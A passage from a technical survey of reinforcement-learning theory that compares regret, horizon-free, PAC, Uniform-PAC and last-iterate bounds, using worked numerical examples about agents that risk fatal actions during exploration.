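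Their lower bound uses a smaller version of the tree, in which the agent makes one choice per episode and one action, picked at random, is slightly better than the rest. With five actions and a million episodes, they set the better action's advantage at 0.12 percentage points. Any algorithm then averages at least 579 excess bad endings in its worst 5 percent of runs. With a somewhat larger advantage, the minimum average for the worst 0.1 percent of runs is about 1,070.

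For an upper bound, Bongole and colleagues use UCBVI with $\delta$ equal to the fraction of worst runs divided by $KH$. For the worst 5 percent in the running example, this raises $L$ from 27 to 43. The bound still grows like $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms, so even in the worst runs, the average number of deaths is eventually a small share of the number of episodes. But the bound keeps UCBVI's constants, and over a million episodes it allows a death in every episode.

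## Scaling each episode's return to at most one

In the running example, every surviving episode had a return of 1, whether it lasted ten steps or ten million. On this scale, a ruined episode loses at most one unit of return, and theorists can ask whether an agent needs more episodes to learn when the episodes are longer. It took from 2018 to 2026 to show that length makes no difference when the number of episodes is large enough. Many had expected that the agent would need more episodes.

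### Even and concentrated rewards

The older rule for keeping the return at most 1 limits each step's reward to $1/H$, which excludes the "spiky" rewards mentioned earlier. In *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, Wang, Du and colleagues therefore require only that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1. Under this rule, a robot can earn 1 for delivering a parcel after a route of 1,000 steps, instead of at most 0.001.

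An algorithm built for the older rule, which caps each step's reward at $1/H$, can still be used, but its guarantee becomes much weaker. One step may now give a reward of 1, so the user has to divide all rewards by $H$ before running the algorithm. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) note in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* that this multiplies the regret bound by $H$ and the number of episodes needed to find a good policy by $H^2$. For episodes of 1,000 steps, these factors are a thousand and a million.

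If rewards and transitions stay the same at every step, the newer rule still restricts where large rewards can occur. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) prove in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent can take an action twice in the same state within one episode, the reward for taking it there is at most $2S/H$. If the agent can return to the state once, it can do so within $S$ steps, and with some luck it can repeat the same loop for the rest of the episode. It then collects the reward at least $H/(2S)$ times, and the total must not exceed 1. With 10 states and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.02. Larger rewards can only come from something the agent cannot repeat within an episode, such as delivering its only parcel.

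### Are longer episodes harder?

An MDP with episodes of one step is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{SAK}$. Jiang and Agarwal, in *Open Problem* (2018), noted that most people regard long horizons as very challenging, yet the best results at the time depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions such as the limit of $1/H$ had hidden the difficulty. They asked for a lower bound that grows with the horizon once these assumptions are removed, and conjectured one of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. For a million episodes of 1,000 steps, with 10 states and 5 actions, this is about 224,000, compared with 7,100 for the contextual bandit.

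Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, gave the first evidence against the conjecture. Their optimistic algorithm, EULER, has a bonus based on variance, like the second version of UCBVI. By the law of total variance, the variances over an episode add up to at most the square of the largest possible return, which is now 1. EULER achieves this without being told how large the return can be. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most

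$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2 + S^{3/2}AH^{5/2}.$$

The leading term has no $H$, but the other terms add up to about 5.5 billion in the example with 1,000 steps. Bounds like this one are uninformative until $K$ is much larger than $H$, but in long tasks such as motor control, the interesting case is when there are fewer episodes than steps per episode.

Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm whose required number of episodes grows only as a power of $\log H$. The algorithm lists the best policy for every MDP whose probabilities and rewards are multiples of some tiny number. At least one of these policies is nearly optimal in the true MDP. The list is enormous, but the bound depends on its length only through the logarithm. To test so many policies with few episodes, the algorithm simulates them using old data. When a simulated policy takes an action in a state, the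 algorithm looks up the next unused outcome recorded for that state and action. It runs new episodes only if the simulation would run out of records too often.

The method takes exponential computing time and about $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy with an optimality gap of at most $\varepsilon$. It guarantees only the quality of the final policy, so the agent may perform badly in any number of episodes during the search.

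The original version of MVP, by Zhang, Ji and Du, removed both drawbacks. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A$, multiplied by powers of logarithms that include $\log H$. In the example, $S^2A$ is only 500.

### Removing the last logarithm

For any episode that a computer could simulate, $\log H$ is small. But if $H$ were $2^K$, then $\log H$ would be proportional to $K$ and the bound would no longer be sublinear. The logarithm comes partly from the sum of $1/N$ over all visits to a state and action. If the agent visits the same pair at almost every step, this sum grows like $\ln(KH)$.

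Li and colleagues were the first to remove $H$ completely. They estimate the probability of a whole episode instead of adding up the errors of its steps. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and the agent's estimate is off by 0.005, so it believes that the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495. An episode with 5,000 of each outcome contains the factor $1.01^{5000}$, an error of about $4 \times 10^{21}$. It also contains $0.99^{5000}$, which cancels nearly all of it:

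$$1.01^{5000} \times 0.99^{5000} = 0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.61.$$

To collect enough data, their algorithm tries every stationary policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. There are $A^S$ of these, or about 9.8 million in the example. The number of episodes is of order $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$, which doesn't depend on $H$ but is exponential in $S$.

*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) made the dependence on $S$ polynomial. Its algorithm first collects many samples of each state and action. From then on, the sum of $1/N$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the final to the initial number of visits. A longer episode raises both numbers, so the ratio doesn't depend on $H$. The regret is of order $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$, which in the example is 50,000 times larger than $\sqrt{SAK}$. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov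 Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "horizon-free" more loosely, for bounds nearly independent of $H$, and proves one for linear MDPs, which can have infinitely many states.

### The 2026 bound

Zhou and colleagues brought the leading term down to the level of the contextual bandit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm's regret is at most a constant times

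$$\sqrt{SAK}\,\log\frac{SAK}{\delta} + S^8A^3\log^2\frac{SAK}{\delta}.$$

The difficulty is that the agent has one estimate of the transition probabilities for each state and action, but uses it to average a different value function at every step, so the estimate must be accurate for all $H$ functions. Bounding the error in each function's average separately brings back $\log H$. Requiring the whole estimated distribution to be accurate instead adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the regret, as it did for UCRL2.

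Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems because the $H$ functions are closely related. When rewards are never negative, extra time can't reduce the best achievable total, so the value of each state never rises as the remaining time shrinks. If we round each value down to a multiple of 0.01, a value between 0 and 1 can change at most 100 times during the episode. With 10 states, there are at most 1,000 changes and so at most 1,001 different rounded functions, however long the episode is. The estimate only has to be accurate for these functions.

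Rounding can increase the variance. If the next state's value is 0.499 or 0.501, rounding down gives 0.49 or 0.50. The difference grows from 0.002 to 0.01, which makes the variance 25 times larger. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the grid only for values far from the average. A second part of the bonus covers values near the average and depends on how much those values vary.

This second part has to stay small over a whole episode. Zhou and colleagues show that the differences between the value of each next state and its expected value add up to at most $2S$ on average, however long the episode is. The variance of the values near the average then adds up to at most a constant times $S$ times the grid spacing. The proof again uses the fact that values only fall with time.

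The third idea is to plan for a slightly shorter episode. Let $\Delta_n(s)$ be the extra value of having $n$ steps left in state $s$ instead of $n-1$. Along the best path, one more step at the start is worth no more than one more step later on:

$$\Delta_H(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{H+1-t}(s_t)\big] \quad \text{for every } t \le H.$$

Adding this up over all $t$ gives $H\Delta_H(s_1)$ on the left. On the right, group the terms by state. Each visit to a state comes with a different number of steps left, so the terms for that state add up to at most its value at the first visit. On average this is no more than the value of the whole episode, $V_1^*(s_1)$. There are $S$ states, so

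$$\Delta_H(s_1) \le \frac{S}{H}\,V_1^*(s_1).$$

With 10 states and 1,000 steps, giving up one step reduces the value by at most 1 percent. The algorithm can therefore leave a short stretch at the end out of its plan. If the agent meets an action it doesn't know well, it abandons the plan and explores for the rest of the episode, and the final stretch guarantees it has enough time. Earlier horizon-free algorithms explored without regard to reward in a separate phase, which made their bounds larger.

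### The size of the second term

With 10 states and 5 actions, $S^8A^3$ is $1.25 \times 10^{10}$. Regret over $K$ episodes can't exceed $K$, so even without constants and logarithms, the bound allows every one of the first 12.5 billion episodes to be ruined.

The leading term becomes the larger one much later. For problems without resets, Zamir and colleagues distinguish the size of a second term from the burn-in, the time until the leading term exceeds it. Size converts to burn-in the same way here, since a second term of size $f$ is smaller than $\sqrt{SAK}$ once $K$ exceeds $f^2/(SA)$. The table gives both thresholds for the example, leaving out constants and logarithms.

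| Bound | Second term | Episodes until the bound is below $K$ | Episodes until $\sqrt{SAK}$ is the larger term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanette and Brunskill, 1,000 steps | 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, MVP | 500 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | none | 125 billion | never |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12.5 billion | 12.5 billion | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

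The example only illustrates the formula, because the formal theorem of Zhou and colleagues assumes at least 200 states and 8 actions. For a problem of that size, the second term is about $10^{21}$. The theorem also assumes that the final stretch is long enough for exploration, which requires episodes of at least eight trillion steps. In shorter episodes, MVP's bound is far more useful despite its dependence on $\log H$, because the natural logarithm of eight trillion is only about 30. Zhou and colleagues show that, in principle, the bound doesn't have to depend on the length of the episode, even when the episode is extremely long.

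They leave open whether the second term can be reduced or removed. If it can be removed, then up to logarithmic factors, learning in an MDP is no harder than in a contextual bandit for any number of episodes. They suggest that someone might instead prove a lower bound on the second term, such as $S^{1+\alpha}A$ for some $\alpha > 0$, which would show that MDPs are harder when $K$ is small.

Their leading term still appears to be the best among bounds that don't depend on $H$. For rewards of up to 1 per step and transitions that vary by step, *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes all the logarithms from the leading term when $K$ is large, but its bound still depends on $H$.

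### Deaths late in an episode

When returns are at most 1, dying on the first of a million steps adds no more to the regret than dying on the first of ten.

The loss from a fatal mistake can also be much less than 1. If rewards are never negative, death takes away only the reward still to come, so the best policy in the warehouse saves the short cut for the end of the episode. In 1,000-step episodes with scaled returns, the short cut earns 0.0004 more than the long route. The robot should accept a risk of falling of up to 0.13 percent for this gain when the expected remaining reward is 0.3, and up to 6.7 percent when it is 0.006. On the last step, the robot should take the short cut even if it is certain to fall.

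Li and colleagues give an example where the best policy always ends in a trap. With their rewards halved to keep the return below 1, an agent earns $1/(2H)$ for each step it stays in the first state. Leaving earns $1/2$ and takes the agent to a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves, for a return of $1 - 1/(2H)$, while an agent that never leaves has a return of $1/2$. If the second state is death, the best policy dies in every episode and has no regret. Li and colleagues use the example for a different purpose, to show how much a policy can lose by ignoring the current time step.

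Because the end of an episode is worth so little, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues chooses actions at random throughout the final stretch if the agent has met no unfamiliar action. For 200 states, this stretch has at least 466,000 steps. A robot with the warehouse short cut among its eight actions would fall before the end of nearly every episode, no matter how much it had learned. The lost reward is less than 0.00003 per episode.

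### The price of death

One way to make late deaths matter is to put a price on them. Suppose ordinary returns lie between 0 and 1, and each death costs an additional $B$, whenever it happens. Returns then span a range of $B+1$, so rescaling them, as for the penalty of 10,000 earlier, turns a bound of $\sqrt{SAK}$ into

$$(B+1)\sqrt{SAK}.$$

The number of episodes needed grows roughly with the square of the penalty for death. When returns are at most 1, finding a policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ takes about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. After dividing all returns by $B+1$, the gap must be at most $\varepsilon/(B+1)$, so the agent needs about $(B+1)^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 5,000 episodes if death has no extra penalty, 605,000 if $B = 10$, and about five billion if $B = 1{,}000$.

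A larger penalty for death hardly reduces the number of deaths that the bound permits. For a million episodes and $B = 1{,}000$, the regret bound is about 7.1 million. Each excess death now adds about 1,000 to the regret, so the bound permits roughly 7,100 of them, as many as when reward depended only on survival. It permits up to 1,000 more if the agent earns extra ordinary reward by taking risks, because that reward offsets some of the regret from the deaths.

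The reason is that the bonus grows along with the price. Take again an action that always kills, for an agent that knows the value of death and has a safe alternative worth half the maximum ordinary return. UCBVI may keep choosing the fatal action as long as

$$N < 49L^2\left(\frac{B+1}{B+1/2}\right)^2.$$

Without a penalty, the limit is $196L^2$ as before, or 176,400 tries for $L = 30$. As the penalty $B$ grows, the limit falls towards $49L^2$, or 44,100 tries, but never goes below that.

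The penalty $B$ does change the policy that the agent eventually learns. For the extra 0.0004 in reward, a robot on its last step should accept a risk of at most 0.04 percent if $B = 1$, but at most one in 2.5 million if $B = 1{,}000$.

The increase in regret can be smaller if no action is very dangerous. Zanette and Brunskill give a second bound for EULER, with a leading term of $\sqrt{\mathbb{Q}^*SAHK}$. Here $\mathbb{Q}^*$ is the largest variance, over all states, actions and steps, of the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. If every action causes death with probability at most $q$, deaths add at most about $q(B+1)^2$ to $\mathbb{Q}^*$. This is about 1 when $B = 1{,}000$ and $q$ is one in a million, but a single action with a 50% chance of death adds about 250,000. In both cases, the bound's second term grows by a factor of $B+1$.

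### A price brings the horizon back

The horizon-free theorems don't in general cover a penalty for death, because they assume that rewards are never negative and a penalty of $B$ violates this. The assumption matters because it ensures that an agent's value never rises as time runs out. With a penalty, the value can rise, since an agent that runs some risk at every step may be better off if the episode ends soon.

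Giving the agent a reward of $B$ for surviving to the end would avoid negative rewards, but that reward has to depend on the step. On the last step, a surviving agent may be taking the same action in the same state as it did many times before. If the reward for that action is the same at every step, then by the lemma of Li and colleagues it can be only a small fraction of the maximum return. The theorems therefore allow the survival reward only if the task ends with a move that the agent can make just once, such as docking at a charging station. Spreading $B$ evenly over the steps would satisfy the theorems in every task, but an agent that died on the last step would again lose almost no reward.

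The standard way to let rewards depend on the step is to treat each state as a different state at each step, as is done when transitions vary by step. For 1,000 steps, this multiplies MVP's leading term by about 32 and raises its second term in the example from 500 to 500 million, before the factor of $B+1$. Since only the final reward depends on the step, a proof for this case might avoid some of the increase.

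### Losses that no reward can offset

Any finite penalty for death sets a rate at which reward can offset deaths. With a penalty of a million, a gain of 0.1 justifies a risk of death of just under one in ten million. Taking that risk in a billion episodes would cause almost 100 deaths on average.

In the two-world example, the safe action returns 0.5 per episode, and the untested action either returns 1 or kills the agent, depending on the world. If $B$ is the penalty for dying, an agent that tries the untested action immediately loses at most $B + 0.5$, in the deadly world. An agent that never tries it loses $0.5K$ over $K$ episodes in the good world. Trying it therefore has the smaller worst-case loss whenever $B$ is less than $(K-1)/2$. This holds for penalties up to 499 with 1,000 episodes and up to about 500,000 with a million, so for any fixed penalty, trying the untested action is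 better by this criterion once there are enough episodes.

Someone who believes that no reward can offset a death would rank policies by their probability of death and use reward only to break ties. No finite penalty for death gives this ranking in every MDP. For any penalty $B$, an MDP could have a policy that raises the return from 0 to 1 at a risk of death smaller than $1/B$, and the agent would prefer it to a risk-free policy with return 0.

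In any single MDP, though, a high enough penalty for death leads to the same choice. There are finitely many ways to assign an action to every state and step, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their probabilities of death. If this difference is $d$, a penalty above $1/d$ outweighs any gain in ordinary return. But the agent would need to know $d$ in advance, and a large enough penalty may make learning impractical. If $d$ is one in a billion, the penalty has to exceed a billion, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by $10^{18}$.

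Using a penalty for death also assumes that the losses from separate deaths add up and that another episode always follows. If a death instead prevents all later episodes, the agent can lose as much as $K$ ordinary returns, so the penalty has to grow with $K$. Setting $B = K$ turns the bound into $(K+1)\sqrt{SAK}$, which for every $K$ is more than the agent could lose by dying in the first episode.

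## Counting bad episodes at every level of severity

Suppose two learners each run for a million episodes in which the best policy always has a return of 1. The first follows the best policy except in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it earns nothing. The second has an optimality gap of $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$. The first learner fails 20 times and has a regret of 20, while the second has a regret of about 2,000. The first learner is therefore better as measured by regret, even though it would keep failing completely at every later power of two, starting with episode 1,048,576. The second learner's gap would be about 0.001 in that episode and would keep shrinking.

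If a return of 1 means survival and 0 means death, there is a case for this ranking, because the first learner causes 20 deaths and the second about 2,000, and the first learner's total stays lower however long they run. But the patient in episode 1,048,576 receives a treatment that has killed all 20 people who had it before. The ranking is also harder to defend if small gaps stand for minor harm. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, want to distinguish a drug policy with a few severe complications from one with many mild side effects, but regret is only the sum of the gaps.

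### PAC and Uniform-PAC

Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes, over an unlimited run, with an optimality gap above $\varepsilon$. A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") limits this number for one chosen $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big(N_\varepsilon > F(S,A,H,1/\varepsilon,\ln(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta,$$

where $F$ is a polynomial. The first learner has no PAC bound for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, because $N_\varepsilon$ is infinite.

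Any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, allows infinitely many severe mistakes. For any such bound, Dann and colleagues construct a learner that meets it but fails each time the bound has grown enough to allow another failure. With a bound of $1+\log_2\log_2 K$, the learner would fail in episodes 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and then not until episode 4,294,967,296. At the more usual rate of $\sqrt K$, failures can be far more frequent. He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that a learner can fail completely in every square-numbered episode, which is 1,000 times in the first million episodes.

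A PAC bound rules out endless severe failures but allows a small permanent error. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a learner whose policy always adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death has $N_\varepsilon = 0$. It meets every PAC bound at that level but causes 5,000 excess deaths per million episodes. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they find a policy with a gap below $\varepsilon$.

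Uniform-PAC requires the limit to hold for every severity at once:

$$\Pr\big(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(S,A,H,1/\varepsilon,\ln(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta.$$

The second learner satisfies this with $F = 1/\varepsilon^2$. Its gap exceeds 0.5 in 3 episodes, 0.1 in 99 and 0.01 in 9,999. A Uniform-PAC learner also converges to the best achievable return with probability at least $1-\delta$, because only finitely many episodes can have a gap above any given $\varepsilon$.

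### From mistake counts to regret

An episode with a gap of 0.3 counts towards $N_\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.3, a range of length 0.3. Adding up the counts over all severities therefore gives the sum of the gaps, which is the regret. No count can exceed $K$ in the first $K$ episodes, so for returns of at most 1,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min\{K,\, F(\varepsilon)\}\, d\varepsilon.$$

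*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states the conversion in this form. If $F(\varepsilon) = C/\varepsilon^2$, the two entries in the minimum are equal at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{C/K}$. The part of the integral below that point is $\sqrt{CK}$ and the part above it is $\sqrt{CK} - C$, so regret is at most $2\sqrt{CK} - C$. For the second learner, with $C = 1$ and a million episodes, the bound is 1,999, almost exactly its true regret.

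An ordinary PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes at only one level of severity, $\varepsilon$. The learner can still lose all the available reward in $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and lose $\varepsilon$ in each of the others, for a total of about $C/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon K$. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$ for a given $K$, this total is of order $K^{2/3}$, or about 19,000 for a million episodes and $C = 1$. Beyond $K$ episodes, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, because $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

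### The conflict with expected regret

Uniform-PAC gives a regret bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$. Dann and colleagues prove that, even in two-armed bandits, no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ and sublinear expected regret over an unlimited run.

Suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.55 and arm 2 with probability 0.5. An algorithm with a PAC bound for an $\varepsilon$ below 0.05 must, with high probability, stop playing arm 2 after some number of tries, $N$. If arm 2's probability is raised to 0.6, it becomes the better arm. The results that led the algorithm to stop playing arm 2 are now less likely, but their probability is still at least $0.8^N$ times what it was. When they occur, the algorithm abandons the better arm and loses an average of 0.05 in every later round. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $K$.

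The chance of giving up the best action for good can be tiny, since $0.8^{100}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, but any positive chance makes the expected loss grow without limit over an unlimited run. If the number of episodes $K$ is known in advance, setting the failure probability $\delta$ to $1/K$ limits the expected loss from failed runs to one episode's return. Therefore, only an agent that runs indefinitely must choose between continually returning to actions that look bad and accepting some chance of permanently giving up the best one.

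### Why a growing bonus never lets go

Standard optimistic algorithms keep returning to fatal actions. Suppose a bandit has one arm that always lets the agent survive, for a reward of 1, and another that always kills it, for a reward of 0. A common bonus for an arm tried $n$ times by round $t$ is $\sqrt{\ln(2t^2/\delta)/n}$. While the agent avoids the fatal arm, that arm's $n$ stays the same but $\ln t$ keeps growing, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough for the agent to try the arm again.

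With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent dies 31 times in the first million rounds and 59 times in the first trillion. Late in the run, $t$ grows by a factor of about 1.65 between one death and the next, much like the pattern of the learner that fails in episodes 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Dann and colleagues find the same fault in UCRL2 and UCBVI. If the user fixes the $T$ in UCBVI's bonus in advance, the bonus doesn't grow, but the guarantee ends at step $T$. To continue indefinitely, the algorithm has to keep raising $T$, which makes it retry every action in every state forever.

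Their own algorithm, UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value"), plans backwards in much the same way as UCBVI, for transitions that vary by step. Its bonuses are multiples of

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln \max\{e, n\} + \ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state at that step. The multiple is 1 for the unknown reward and $H-h$ for the value of the next state. The number of episodes doesn't appear, so the bonus changes only when the agent tries the action. Once the bonus is too small to make a bad action look best, time alone can't revive it.

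The double logarithm is necessary because the confidence bounds must hold for every $n$ at once. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of $n$ coin tosses will, for some large $n$, differ from its expected value by more than any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. A bonus of order $\sqrt{(\ln\ln n)/n}$ is just large enough to cover these deviations. The extra factor enlarges the bonus only slightly, since $\ln\ln n$ is 1.5 for a hundred tries and 2.6 for a million.

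### UBEV's bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ at once, the number of episodes in which UBEV has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{1+\varepsilon S^2A,\; S\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Returns here can be as high as $H$. The regret is at most of order $H^2(\sqrt{SAK} + S^3A^2)$, again up to logarithms. Dann and colleagues also give a lower bound of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which UBEV matches up to a factor of $H$ when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(S^2A)$.

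For 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound allows 200,000 episodes in which the agent loses more than half the maximum return, and 500 million in which it loses more than 1 percent. These figures leave out logarithms and constants, and the proof contains constants as large as 9,216. The bound stays finite however long the agent runs, but it is no more protective early on than the regret bounds.

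In simulations on randomly generated MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed mainly in using the logarithm of time. Three older PAC algorithms would not have updated their policies even once in ten million episodes on a 5-state MDP. To make them learn, Dann and colleagues shortened the algorithms' waiting periods by factors of a thousand to a million, which voided the algorithms' guarantees. The published plots show one random MDP of each size, but other random seeds gave similar results.

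### A limit on every episode

Uniform-PAC limits how many bad episodes occur but not when. A bound of $1/\varepsilon^2$ permits one episode with a gap of 1, which could come after a billion perfect ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose a guarantee for each episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in every episode $k$ must satisfy

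$$V_1^* - V_1^{\pi_k} \;\le\; F(\delta, k),$$

where the values are averages over the random starting state and $F$ is a product of powers of $1/k$ and $\ln k$. For a useful guarantee, $F$ must eventually fall towards zero.

The best possible bound on the gap in episode $k$ is of order $1/\sqrt k$, apart from logarithms. If the gaps fell faster than that in every problem, their sum would grow more slowly than $\sqrt K$, which the lower bound for bandits rules out. An algorithm with this guarantee is also Uniform-PAC, because a gap of at most $c/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$ can exceed $\varepsilon$ only in the first $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the smallest nonzero gap is $\Delta$, the agent makes no mistakes after about $c^2/\Delta^2$ episodes.

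Optimistic algorithms fail this test. Those with a logarithm of time in the bonus can't satisfy the guarantee at all, because they never stop trying bad arms. Liu and colleagues also study lil'UCB, a bandit algorithm whose bonus has a double logarithm, like UBEV's. It is Uniform-PAC with a near-optimal bound, but in the bandit with one safe and one fatal arm, their version with $\delta = 0.05$ chooses the fatal arm in rounds 2, 6, 23, 87, 390 and about 10,380.

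The last death comes after a long wait because the agent compares two bonuses. After five deaths, the fatal arm's bonus is 1.026, slightly more than the reward difference of 1. The agent returns to the fatal arm when the safe arm's bonus falls below 0.026, which takes more than 10,000 tries of the safe arm. After the sixth death, the fatal arm's bonus is below 1 and the agent never tries that arm again.

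Liu and colleagues consider two arms with fixed rewards that differ by $\Delta$, and prove that lil'UCB last plays the worse arm no earlier than a round of order $1/\Delta^4$. If that last mistake occurs in round $t$, its gap $\Delta$ is at least of order $t^{-1/4}$, far above the ideal $t^{-1/2}$. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, their proof shows that the last mistake comes after round 145,000. This bound is conservative, since calculating the bonuses directly puts the last mistake near round 1.6 billion.

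### Elimination

Elimination algorithms meet the guarantee by never returning to an action they have rejected. Successive elimination plays all remaining arms equally often and drops an arm when its highest plausible value is below another arm's lowest plausible value. In the same bandit, it drops the fatal arm after 23 deaths.

| Rule, with $\delta = 0.05$ | Deaths in the first million rounds | Last death |
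|---|---|---|
| Bonus with the logarithm of time | 31 | Never stops |
| lil'UCB | 6 | About round 10,380 |
| Successive elimination | 23 | Round 46 |

Elimination has the strongest guarantee in this example but leads to almost four times as many deaths as lil'UCB, because it gathers its evidence by playing both arms equally. Liu and colleagues remark that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first and higher regret later. Here the rule with the logarithm of time has higher regret than elimination after about 30,000 rounds, but lil'UCB never does.

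In an MDP, the objects to eliminate are whole policies. Ten states, five actions and ten steps allow $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, so the agent can't test each one separately. Liu and colleagues instead have it learn the transition probabilities well enough to estimate the value of every policy from the same data. Their algorithm works in phases:

1. It runs a variant of UCBVI that ignores the real rewards and treats its own uncertainty as the reward. This sends the agent to states and actions it knows little about, using only policies that it has not yet eliminated.
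2. It uses the estimated transitions and the real rewards to calculate the value of every remaining policy.
3. It drops the policies that are clearly worse than the best one and starts a longer phase with the rest.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in every episode $k$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^3AH^5}{k}}\;\ln\frac{kSAH}{\delta}.$$

The resulting regret is $SH$ times the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm is also impractical to run because it has to evaluate and compare exponentially many policies. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists, perhaps one that eliminates actions instead of policies. They also suspect the guarantee may be incompatible with an only logarithmic dependence on $H$. The horizon-free methods they tried give no way to use one phase's data to start the next phase with a better policy.

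Even this guarantee permits fatal episodes at the start. In the two-armed bandit, the proven limit for successive elimination is above 1 for about the first 490 rounds, so it allows a death in each of them. In the MDP example, the expression above falls below the maximum return only after about five billion episodes, even without its constant. As in the two-world example, the agent's only evidence comes from its own episodes. In up to a fraction $\delta$ of runs, it may eliminate the best policy, which it can then never use again.

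### Occasional mistakes with falling probability

An algorithm can also keep every action available and try the bad ones less and less often. Tsallis-INF, an existing algorithm, does this by drawing an arm at random each round, favouring those with better past results. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2025) proves that in any fixed bandit the algorithm's expected gap in round $t$ falls like $1/t$, and that this order is exact when there is a single best arm.

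This is much faster than $1/\sqrt t$, but it averages over the random choice of arm. A gap of 0.001 may mean that the agent plays a fatal arm once in a thousand rounds. The sum of these probabilities grows logarithmically, so the expected number of such rounds grows without limit. Tsallis-INF therefore has sublinear expected regret at all times but never permanently stops playing a bad arm, as the theorem of Dann and colleagues requires. The bound's constant grows like $\Delta^{-8}$ as the smallest difference between arms, $\Delta$, shrinks. With two arms and $\Delta = 0.1$, the bound is above 1 for about the first 12 billion rounds, even without including a further unspecified constant.

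In a bandit, guarantees for each round can be as good as guarantees on average. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how guarantees for each round can be weaker when two players learn against each other. The gap is the total the players could gain if each switched to the best reply. If the players see only their own rewards, the gap of their average strategies can fall like $t^{-1/2}$, but the gap in each round can fall no faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. After a million rounds, these rates are 0.001, 0.01 and about 0.03.

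*The Harder Path* (2026) proves a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ and explains the reason for it. In some games, as one player approaches its best strategy, the other player's actions become almost equally good, so that player needs a very long time to learn which is better. Hait and colleagues restore the rate of $t^{-1/2}$ by letting each player see the opponent's actions. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the problem without that extra information in games with many states, where the value of later play also changes as the players learn.

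### Large state spaces

UBEV counts visits to each state, which is useless if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. He et al. extend Uniform-PAC to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. The usual optimistic method fits one regression to all past data, so its bonus contains the logarithm of the number of episodes, which causes the same endless retries as in a bandit.

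Their algorithm, FLUTE, divides the data into levels instead. An observation goes to the first level $l$ where its uncertainty, given the data already there, is above $2^{-l}$. Each observation reduces the uncertainty at its level, so a level can hold only a limited number of them. The bonus at that level can then depend on $l$ rather than on the number of episodes. Each level gives an optimistic estimate, and FLUTE uses the lowest available one, which is still optimistic. Up to logarithmic factors, at most order $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes have a gap above $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states.

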